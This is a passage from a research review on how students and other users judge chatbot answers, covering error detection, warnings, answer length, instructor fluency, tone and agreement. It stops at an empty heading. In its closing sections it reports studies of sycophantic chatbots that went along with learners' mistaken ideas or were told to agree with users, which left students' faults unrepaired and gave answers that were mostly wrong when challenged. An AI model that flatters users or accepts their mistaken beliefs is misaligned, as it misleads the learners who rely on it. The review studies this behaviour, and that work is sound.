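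That explanation is plausible and agrees with older research on worked examples, in which students learned by finding and correcting mistakes in other people's solutions. It also fits the half-wrong group's lack of a significant gain, because learners soon stop relying on messages that are always wrong but have no such clear signal when some messages are helpful. With only about 63 learners per group, though, the difference between the half-wrong and all-wrong groups could be due to chance. The two tests also used identical questions and were close together, so the gains may not last.

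The harm that Li and colleagues found remains a concern despite these results. Steinbach's learners apparently benefited when errors were frequent enough to notice, whereas Li's learners missed most of the errors and got the practice problems wrong. Because ordinary chatbots are mostly right, students have little reason to be generally suspicious of them and probably respond to their occasional errors more as Li's learners did.

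### What students do when they have the chatbot's answer in front of them

Students can also adopt a chatbot's wrong answer without being asked to judge it. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with master's students at a German university, who labelled each option in multiple-choice questions true or false. Some students saw GPT-4o's labels and explanations beside the questions, and the researchers included questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly.

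In a data visualization course, GPT-4o scored 18 out of 20 on a test, better than most of the students. Eleven students took the test alone and then again with GPT-4o's answers. Their average rose from 16.2 to 17.1, and seven of them improved. In a computer vision course, GPT-4o scored 27 out of 32, while nine students averaged 30.3 alone and 30.0 with its answers. None of the nine improved and two got worse. In both courses, the students' answers moved closer to GPT-4o's, which helped the group that had scored lower than GPT-4o on average and slightly hurt the group that had scored higher.

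Stamatakis and colleagues report how similar the nine students' answers on the computer vision test were to GPT-4o's. If this means the share of the 32 labels that matched, we can calculate from the average scores how many right and wrong labels the students accepted on average.

| | Right answers where GPT-4o was wrong (of 45) | Right answers where GPT-4o was right (of 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 34 | 239 |
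| With GPT-4o's answers | 27 | 243 |

When shown the chatbot's answers, the students rejected 27 of its 45 wrong labels (60%) and accepted every correct one. The AUC was 0.80, among the best results in this field, but these students had just studied the topic and had already taken the test once. After seeing GPT-4o's answers, they also got seven labels wrong that they had got right on their own. The groups were small, and the researchers found no conclusive effect of the chatbot on scores in either course.

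Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, studied adoption in a larger trial. They taught 318 university students a subject new to them, either game theory or Python, and gave about two-thirds of them access to GPT-4o. The students then had 20 minutes for an assignment. The researchers used the chat logs to determine whether each student had tried a problem before asking, what the student wanted from the chatbot and how the student's answer changed afterwards. They then classified each student by main pattern of use.

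In game theory, 47 of the 158 students with access to the chatbot (30%) mainly copied its answers with little reasoning of their own. In Python, 28 of 54 (52%) did so. Copying was safer in Python because GPT-4o answered nearly all the problems correctly, so students who copied had few errors to notice, though they may have learned little. Students earned money for good scores on both the assignment and the later exam, which made copying more attractive.

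Another 24 game theory students, again about 15%, mainly identified and corrected the chatbot's errors. This is a share of students, whereas the similar reporting rate in Li's experiment is a share of errors. Students whom the researchers placed in other categories may also have corrected errors. The trial shows that some beginners catch a chatbot's mistakes in ordinary coursework, but not how many mistakes the others missed.

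### Differences between learners

Li and colleagues found that learners who had used chatbots less, and those whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped most among learners with less prior knowledge of statistics and among women. Reporting and practice scores can diverge because a learner who knows some statistics may overlook the chatbot's error and still solve the problem her own way, while a beginner has only the chatbot's answer to rely on. The reason for the larger drop among women is unclear. The study divided 177 participants between several groups, so all of these differences need confirmation from other studies.

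The finding about prior knowledge has the most support from other studies. Mathematics learners with more prior knowledge recognised wrong feedback more readily, and in both of Yi's courses, students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem first, question the chatbot's answer or correct it. None of Yi's students had taken the subject before, so they probably differed in their knowledge of related mathematics or programming. In the game theory course, students from higher-ranked universities were also more likely to do these things.

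On these results, the students who most need help are the least able to use it. Li suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and introduce them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. That would reduce the harm from undetected errors, but beginners would lose a source of explanations that are mostly correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chatbot's error rate, which differs widely between subjects and has fallen since these experiments.

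Attitudes to chatbots matter as well as knowledge of the subject. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, reports that users who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and more likely to when it was right. This suggests that more trusting users tend to follow a chatbot's answer whether or not it is correct. Users who knew more about chatbots did better when the answer was wrong, in line with the low reporting rate among Li's less experienced learners. However, people who know a lot about chatbots may differ from others in many ways, so these associations do not show that teaching students about chatbots would have the same effect.

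### Whether warnings and lessons help

A warning can lead students to accept fewer wrong answers just by making them suspicious of every answer. To find out whether it helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones, researchers have to show them correct answers as well and count how many of those they reject.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a warning on seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The 252 pupils in the analysis practised linear equations with a fox character called Maddox, who offered hints and feedback. Some pupils read three times that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Maddox never made a mistake, because the researchers had written his messages in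 advance without a language model.

Pupils who read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). They did not make significantly fewer errors or take significantly longer. With a standard correction for testing three outcomes, the difference in hints would fall just short of significance. It is surprising that pupils who had been warned about the tutor asked it for more help. They may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The tutor gave no wrong hints, so the experiment can't show whether the warning changed pupils' ability to tell right hints from wrong ones. The extra requests also give no sign that the warning lowered pupils' trust enough to put them off using the tutor.

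*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which, by contrast, much of the advice was bad. In March and April 2024, 199 students in a Canadian university database course answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4. For half of them, the tutor's replies included reminders to check the information.

The tutor misled students, though the researchers had not planned this. The question allowed several correct options, and students tended to ask about one at a time. Bo and colleagues suspect that the model agreed too readily with whatever a student proposed. After students used the tutor, their average score on a question worth one mark fell by 0.10, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Yet they had started out somewhat sceptical, on average slightly disagreeing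 that chatbots' responses were accurate and reliable. Some did notice errors, including one who complained afterwards that the tutor "confidently said things that were wrong" and contradicted the lecture slides.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, while the others lost 0.14. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw reminders also wrote longer messages, perhaps because they were explaining their own thinking or questioning the tutor's. This could mean that they judged the advice more carefully. But because so much of the advice on this question was bad, a student who ignored all of it would also have kept her marks. The researchers did not compare the reminders' effect on good and bad advice, so we cannot tell whether discrimination improved. Students' ratings of how far they trusted the tutor did not differ significantly between the groups,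 so the experiment doesn't establish that the reminders lowered trust either. (Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, and found that learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers.)

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment from October 2024 in which 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solved eight mathematics puzzles designed for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, and four of the eight recommendations were wrong. The pupils first decided whether to use the recommendation. If they rejected it, they chose from the remaining options.

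Before the puzzles, 19 of the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 28.5% of the correct ones. Pupils who had read the longer text adopted slightly fewer wrong recommendations (48.7% compared with 55.9%), but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The longer text made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at finding its mistakes.

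Zheng and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. In half of their sessions, the assistant asked two questions about the participant's preferences before making a recommendation. Participants who answered these questions were more satisfied, spent less time reading the recommendations and accepted more of them, both correct and incorrect.

| | Accepted when correct | Accepted when incorrect | AUC |
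|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.63 |
| Puppart and Aru, longer text on ChatGPT | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.57 |
| Zheng and colleagues, no questions first | 61% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Zheng and colleagues, questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.62 |

The longer text lowered acceptance and the questions raised it, but neither improved discrimination by much, if at all. The drop from 0.63 to 0.57 is too small to support a conclusion with 36 pupils. Zheng's participants could also ask for changes out of personal taste, so some of their rejections of correct recommendations were not mistakes. Teaching chatbots often ask students questions before explaining something. If students react as these adults did, the questions could make them like the explanations more and check them less.

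Refusing a recommendation also doesn't prove that a pupil has found the error. Puppart and Aru's pupils refused wrong recommendations 69 times and then chose the right answer 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. On two of the puzzles, 19 of the 34 refusals led to the right answer, but on the other two only 3 of 35 did. Most of the refusals on those last two puzzles probably came from general doubt or a wish to solve the puzzle without help.

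Taking more time did not clearly make pupils better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Pupils who spent longer deciding about wrong recommendations adopted fewer of them, but the same was true of correct recommendations. Slower pupils may simply have been more doubtful.

Puppart and Aru point out that short texts reduced reliance on wrong advice in some earlier experiments, but those experiments used simulated AI systems rather than a chatbot the participants already knew. One of those texts warned that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Readers can use a warning like that to decide which answers to doubt, whereas they would have to guess after reading a general account of ChatGPT's limitations. The Estonian text may also have taught pupils less about errors than the researchers intended. Pupils who read it felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT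 works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations and risks.

Whether general suspicion helps students depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and students behave like these pupils. Those who had read the longer text would adopt about one fewer wrong answer than the others, but would reject 16 more correct ones. Outside an experiment, a student who rejects a correct answer can still work it out herself and may learn from doing so, but she might also settle on a wrong answer. As chatbots become more accurate, a warning that only lowers trust prevents fewer mistakes and leads students to reject more correct answers.

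## Answer length: what students like, believe and check

Teachers and researchers use warnings and lessons to change how students read a chatbot's answers. Developers can also change the answers themselves, and length is one of the easiest features to control because a short instruction to the model is often enough. To choose a length, a developer needs to know how it affects whether students like an answer, whether they believe it and how easily they find its errors. Most studies address only one of these questions, and a length that does well on one may do badly on another.

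### Which length students prefer

Limited evidence suggests that students prefer short answers. *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (MacNeil, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in a Finnish web development course in summer 2022. Students could open GPT-3 explanations of 13 pieces of code in the online textbook. Each explanation went through the code line by line, summarized it or listed its main concepts. For one program, the summary was a single sentence and the line-by-line explanation was five bullet points. Students opened line-by-line explanations 103 times, more often than the other two types combined, but rated them least useful for learning.

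The researchers had only 45 usable ratings across all three types, and the differences were not significant. The line-by-line button was also the leftmost, which may be why students clicked it most. The types differed in more than length, since a summary gives the purpose of the code and a line-by-line explanation may only restate it. The low ratings are more informative. When the researchers reread the explanations rated one or two out of five, nearly all were correct, but some dwelt on trivial details. Students probably marked these down because they were tedious, not because they seemed wrong.

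Students in the same course can want different lengths. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was trained on staff's past answers in a Swiss calculus course and replied to students on the course forum in autumn 2025. Of the 54 students who wrote comments in a survey, 32.7% preferred succinct hints and 35.2% preferred detailed steps, a difference of about one student. The right length probably depends on the request. More than a third of the forum users in the survey said they asked for hints on how to start an exercise, and a full solution would spoil the exercise. Instructors who assessed the model before its launch found its detail helpful when a student wanted an explanation, but often excessive when the student wanted a hint or a quick check.

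People can find longer answers more helpful even when the length draws a complaint. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions*, Krupp, Bley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's tips for four questions with tips written by experts. GPT-4's tips averaged about 150 words and the experts' averaged 39. Thirteen educators and ten students saw both tips for each question without knowing who had written them. They found GPT-4's tips significantly more helpful overall and preferred them on three of the four questions, although one rater complained that GPT-4's tip was "more like a lecture note instead of a tip". The raters also thought GPT-4's tips gave away more of the answer, which may be part of their appeal. The educators noticed this more than the students did.

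In a separate experiment by the same team, 46 students received only one tip per question. They did not rate GPT-4's tips and the experts' tips significantly differently for helpfulness. The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. A long tip may also look more helpful mainly when students see it next to a short one.

Prior knowledge may affect which length a student prefers. Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *EduVidQA*, asked ten university students to choose between two answers to each of five questions about computer science lectures, and to say which qualities decided each choice. The researchers had altered one answer in each pair, for example by shortening it or making it wordier. Students cited clarity most often. The seven undergraduates tended to favour depth, and the three graduate students conciseness. Three people are far too few to establish a difference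 between levels of study, but the pattern is plausible because someone who knows the basics may need only the missing step. In the Finnish course, too, students tended to find the explanations less useful if they already knew what the code did.

Poor organisation may bother students more than length. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) gave 31 graduate students help with verbal reasoning questions in four styles: brief bullet points, four or five paragraphs, a list with the least relevant points first, and vague guidance. Of the 29 students who afterwards marked which features had affected their understanding, 16 chose length, 21 vagueness and 25 lack of structure.

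None of these studies shows that students would give up correctness for brevity. In the Finnish and quantum computing studies, nearly all the answers were correct, so students did not have to choose between the two. A direct test would ask students which they prefer among short and long versions of both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments instead measured whether people, mostly adults who were not students, believed answers or noticed errors.

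### Which length people believe

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 adults in the United States through Prolific, with a median age of 34. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. One multiple-choice question was about what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together (their velocity). Other participants judged answers to trivia questions.

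The researchers also measured the model's own confidence, which chatbot users normally don't see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the highest of the probabilities for A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in its answer. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

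| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Trivia |
| Correct answers by the model | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of people's confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The AUC values for people come from a first experiment, in which 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated correct from incorrect answers much better than people's judgments did, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. People's confidence was also further from the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's expected calibration error was about 0.29, or 29 percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly too confident.

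Participants who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging answers. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others. The Göttingen physics students' self-assessments were more informative on the two easier questions, perhaps because the material was close to their own course.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they conveyed. Each of the 179 new participants saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and answers with no explanation. The texts began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". No participant saw the same question twice, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in each of the nine combinations of length and confidence, so longer explanations did not go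 with easier questions or more accurate answers.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. This is strong evidence of an effect, but it does not show that the effect was large. The evidence moderately favoured no real difference between long explanations and none in how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.54 and 0.57, respectively).

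A long explanation usually contains more reasons, so it can be reasonable to have more confidence in the answer. But if participants had used those reasons well, they should have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. These participants had little alternative. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. A student who is new to a topic is in much the same position, but one who is revising it may be able to use the extra reasons.

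Explanations can mislead people for reasons other than length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged answers they could not check. A model's step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation written by the model could make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer produced the least false trust, and people still detected errors well.

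### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, those that began with "I am somewhat sure" less, and those that began with "I am not sure" least. This held for all three models. But the researchers used every wording with every question, so "I am sure" could appear above an answer in which the model had little confidence.

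To estimate the effect of an informative signal, the researchers reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's confidence. The matching wording was "not sure" when the model's confidence was below a lower threshold, "somewhat sure" when it was between that and a higher threshold, and "sure" when it was above the higher one. In these judgments, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

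This was a simulation, so it can't show how people would react to a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They had a better idea of which answers to doubt, and that could still help a student with a textbook decide what to look up first.

Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A signal that never changes can't show learners which answers to check, and the general text about ChatGPT that the Estonian pupils read had the same limitation. Li and colleagues suggest making the signal more credible and keeping learners engaged with the material even when they turn away from the chatbot.

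### Which length helps people find errors

Li and colleagues also tested a less verbose chatbot. It helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. Like the team's earlier experiment, this one was quasi-experimental.

The result makes sense because a reader can find a fallacy in the text itself. Suppose a chatbot says that students who sleep more get better marks, then concludes that more sleep must cause better marks. The gap between the evidence and the conclusion is easier to see in three sentences than in three paragraphs. But if the chatbot gives a wrong formula for the standard deviation, a learner who doesn't know the formula has to look it up, however short the answer is. The errors in the team's earlier experiment were factual, so shorter answers alone might not have led learners to report many more of them.

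Answers can also be too short to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions, such as whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. They divided the answers, which were 42 to 150 words long, into short, medium and long thirds. They planted errors in seven answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice that the two did not match.

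The percentages below are the researchers' statistical estimates, from which we can calculate the AUC in the same way as for the programming studies.

| Length of answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when incorrect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.55 |

People rejected incorrect answers of medium length more than half the time, but usually accepted short and long ones. Short answers may contain too little reasoning to expose a false conclusion, and long ones may make the contradiction hard to find. However, each question came with only one answer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of the question. There were only seven incorrect answers, two or three of each length, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. The estimates are also imprecise, with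 95% intervals for the rate of rejecting incorrect answers running from 36% to 71% for medium length and from 17% to 49% for long answers.

### Longer replies in course logs

Chatbots often write much longer answers than those in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence in which students used GPT-4o mini during 2024 and 2025. Across 1,718 occasions when a student was still confused after a reply, the chatbot's next reply averaged 442 words, about three times the length of the longest answer in that experiment.

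For every additional 100 words in the chatbot's reply, the odds that the student then showed understanding were about 20% lower, and the odds of renewed confusion were about 10% higher. At the average rates in the logs, understanding would fall from about 12% to 10% and confusion would rise from about 26% to 28%. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter.

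These figures depend on how the researchers defined understanding. They used a language model to classify the students' messages, and counted a change of topic without further confusion as a sign of understanding. A student who gave up and changed topic would therefore also be counted as understanding. In most cases, students showed neither understanding nor renewed confusion.

Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, found a similar pattern in a web development course. Between September 2025 and June 2026, three OpenAI models in turn (o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5) commented on students' incorrect programs. When the feedback was 205 characters (roughly 35 words) longer, the odds that the student's next submission was correct were about half as high. Students also needed about 21% more attempts to succeed and took about 25% longer to submit again.

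A harder problem can cause both a long reply and a failed next step, so a link between the two does not show that chatbots should write less. If a program is missing a bracket, one sentence of feedback is enough and the student can fix it at once. A program with three faults needs a paragraph, and the student may well fail again however good the paragraph is.

Suppose that length has no effect. Students bring the chatbot 100 small problems and 100 large ones, and they solve 70% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones whether the reply is short or long. The chatbot gives short replies to 80 of the small problems and 20 of the large ones, and long replies to the rest.

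| | Small problems solved | Large problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| After short replies | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| After long replies | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |

Long replies look much worse in the last column, although they did no harm.

Mihaylova and colleagues removed part of this problem by allowing for differences between students and between exercises, so the difficulty of an exercise can't easily explain their result. But two students can get the same exercise wrong in very different ways, and they did not measure how far each program was from a correct one. Sharmin and colleagues likewise could not fully account for how serious each student's confusion was. Both teams call for experiments on answer length.

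Long replies may still do some harm, since earlier research that Sharmin and colleagues review suggests that students are less likely to finish reading long feedback. But a reply's content also seems to matter, apart from its length. In their logs, students' odds of showing understanding were about twice as high after a reply with an example, comparison or analogy as after other replies of the same length, though only 90 replies contained one. In the programming course, students made fewer further attempts after feedback designed to cover several faults than after equally long feedback on a single fault. Shortening replies by cutting examples or leaving out faults could therefore make them worse.

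### Liking short answers and trusting long ones

A student can find a short answer more convenient and still think a longer one is more likely to be correct. For example, she might ask two chatbots which statistical test suits her data. One names a test in 20 words. The other names the same test in 120 words and discusses its assumptions and the alternatives. She gives the short answer four stars and the long one three because she wants to get on with her assignment. If asked how likely each answer was to be correct, she might say 70% for the short one and 80% for the long one, because the second chatbot seems to have considered more.

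Her ratings are consistent, because the stars reflect how much she had to read and the percentages reflect how well informed each answer seemed. If the test is the wrong one, the longer answer is more likely to mislead her, even though she liked it less. But it might also give her a better chance of noticing the mistake, if it lists an assumption that her data clearly violate.

The evidence on liking and belief comes from different people and tasks, so this combination is plausible but not established. Other students may both like and trust the longer answer, as some raters of the quantum computing tips perhaps did. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred detailed and generally longer explanations, and suggest that training models on such preferences may make their explanations overly convincing.

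People can also prefer help that is less useful to them. Friedman and colleagues cite research by Chen et al. in which people preferred more help from AI because it saved effort, but did better on a test after a moderate amount. Mihaylova and colleagues cite an experiment by Santos et al. in which participants preferred GPT-4o's ordinary explanations of programming errors, but fixed the errors faster with explanations from a specially trained model.

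A developer who compares a brief chatbot with a wordy one by counting thumbs-up may pick the one whose mistakes students are less likely to notice. Statistical corrections for length can make the comparison fairer, but they don't show which answers students believed. Mihaylova and colleagues propose letting students choose between a hint about one fault and a fuller diagnosis, and measuring preference, performance and understanding separately.

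## Tone, fluency, format and source labels

Two answers of the same length can differ in tone, such as warm or brisk, and in format, such as a list of steps or a paragraph. Students may also judge the same answer differently depending on whether they think a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Much of the research on style starts from processing fluency, the ease of taking in information. When text is easy to read, people tend to feel that it is more likely to be true and that they understand it better. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* explains that audiences often take this ease as a sign of quality, even when the content is the same. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which students expected to remember material better if it was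 in larger or clearer type, but did not remember it better.

Judging by ease often works because simple material is easier to learn, as Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* points out. It fails when the ease comes from something other than the content. The article's second part questions how much this matters outside the laboratory, since few textbooks use blurry type or upside-down passages. Chatbots rarely produce text that is hard to read either. But if correct and incorrect answers are equally smooth, a student can't use smoothness to tell them apart, and it may make her too confident in both.

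### Fluent and halting lecturers

In the best-known classroom experiment on fluency, from 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long. In both, the same instructor explained a scientific concept from the same script. In the fluent version, she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from her notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly.

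Students rated the fluent instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average for qualities such as preparation, knowledge and effectiveness, and the halting instructor 1.5. Yet the two groups' scores on a later memory test did not differ significantly. Students who watched the halting version predicted their scores fairly accurately, while those who watched the fluent version expected to recall about twice as much as they did.

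Carpenter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, because one minute is too short for a dull speaker to lose an audience. Students saw identical slides and heard the same content in either a confident or a hesitant voice. In the first of three experiments, with 70 students in the analysis, those who heard the hesitant voice rated the instructor as less knowledgeable. The groups scored 66% and 65% on the test, and this time both had predicted 62%, so the fluent lecture improved the ratings without making students overconfident. In the third experiment, where students were tested a day later, the fluent lecture did lead to more overconfidence among those who based their predictions on the instructor.

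In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter (2022) used the same lecture with 112 students who watched on their own computers. Students who heard the fluent version rated the instructor as more effective and thought they had learned more, but their test scores did not differ from those of students who heard the halting version. Witherby and Carpenter had expected that students at home might stop paying attention to a halting speaker and learn less. A second experiment also varied picture quality, which had no effect on any outcome, so not everything that makes a lecture easier to watch changes students' judgments. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues used a different lecture and found the result stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

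*Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. In its three experiments, students who watched a fluent lecturer expected to remember more and did remember more. Wilford also co-wrote the 2013 study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the different result. Good delivery may sometimes help students learn, in which case their higher ratings would be partly justified.

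In all these experiments the halting lecturer was as accurate as the fluent one, so the results are good evidence that delivery changes ratings but don't show that it makes students believe errors. Evidence from chatbots is less direct. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants learned with an ordinary chatbot or with versions that, for example, gave guided hints. Those who used the ordinary chatbot had a strong sense of understanding but the lowest measured learning. The other versions also demanded more thought, so fluency may not explain the result.

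In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 58% of physics students agreed that help from a language model can leave them with false confidence in their understanding. When the researchers compared each student's answers, 67% saw more of this risk in a model's help than in an instructor's.

### Friendly and direct chatbots

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's tone in an experiment that tested neither students nor judgments of fact. They asked 470 adults in the United States to imagine arriving at a train station in an unfamiliar city without their phone or documents, and gave them eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. To find the way, 312 asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 for directions, and the other 158 read written directions. A friendly version of the chatbot encouraged participants and a direct version kept to the point, but both revealed the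 same route step by step. At the end, everyone chose one of 15 numbered buildings.

People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one. They scored their conversations about 102 compared with 96 on a scale from 19 to 133, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to find the embassy with the friendly chatbot (76% compared with 62%). Participants with written directions did best, perhaps because they did not have to spend time on a conversation.

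Warmth may not explain the better performance, because the friendly chatbot also repeated directions when people seemed confused, wrote longer messages and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. A direct chatbot that repeated its directions might have done as well.

Participants who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who did not (p = 0.25). Derner and colleagues never told participants whether they had chosen correctly, so they could judge the conversation but not its result. A student who never learns that an explanation was wrong is in the same position. Participants also did not rate the friendly chatbot as significantly more helpful, although more of them succeeded with it.

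Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of chatbot use, satisfaction rose by 2.6 points and the odds of finding the embassy fell by about 15%. The friendly tone seemed to help women more than men, but the difference was not significant.

Students disagree about which tone they prefer. The University of Auckland's *What do students want from AI chatbots?* describes two study assistants, a warm one called John, who wore casual clothes and wrote "spot on!", and a competent one called Jack, who wore a suit and wrote "correct". Engineering students tended to favour Jack, while others appreciated John's encouragement and thorough explanations, and some wanted a mixture. The article gives no figures. The preferences may not be about tone alone, since one engineering student liked Jack partly for pointing out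 things John had missed.

### Agreement with the student

A friendly chatbot can also be too ready to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which can include flattering users and accepting their mistaken beliefs.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how an agreeable chatbot affects learners. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine learning programs to repair, each with four planted faults. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both chatbots were based on GPT-4.1 and answered open questions with similar accuracy, but they responded differently when a student was wrong. In one program, for instance, the model followed its training data too closely. If a student thought the model was too simple and asked how to make it more complex, the agreeable chatbot tended to go along with the idea, while the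 other tended to correct the student.

With the corrective chatbot, students recovered on average 49% of the performance lost to the faults, compared with 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly above zero. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

The experiment does not isolate tone, because the agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice. It does show that ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of help. A smaller difference in ratings could have gone undetected with 24 students. Each student also used the chatbots on different programs, so none of them saw two replies to the same question.

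Adults who were not studying reacted less favorably to disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of GPT-5.4 mini told to put accuracy first, to agree mildly or to agree strongly, or to a version with no special instructions. Half the participants discussed policies such as a ban on single-use plastics, and half received feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test without these participants, the researchers challenged each version's answers to factual questions. When challenged, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60% and the one told to agree strongly 9%.

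Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with people often. Naveed and Fain describe a gap between accuracy and approval, but participants had not seen the factual test, so the chatbot's correct answers on it could not have lowered their ratings. They probably disliked having the chatbot challenge their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people preferred agreement, and that they trusted a model 6 to 9% more when it took the user's side.

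The undergraduates did not give the corrective chatbot lower ratings. Someone with a broken program may welcome a correction more than someone defending an opinion, so teachers should not assume that students will rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them, though they can't count on higher ratings either.

### Structured answers

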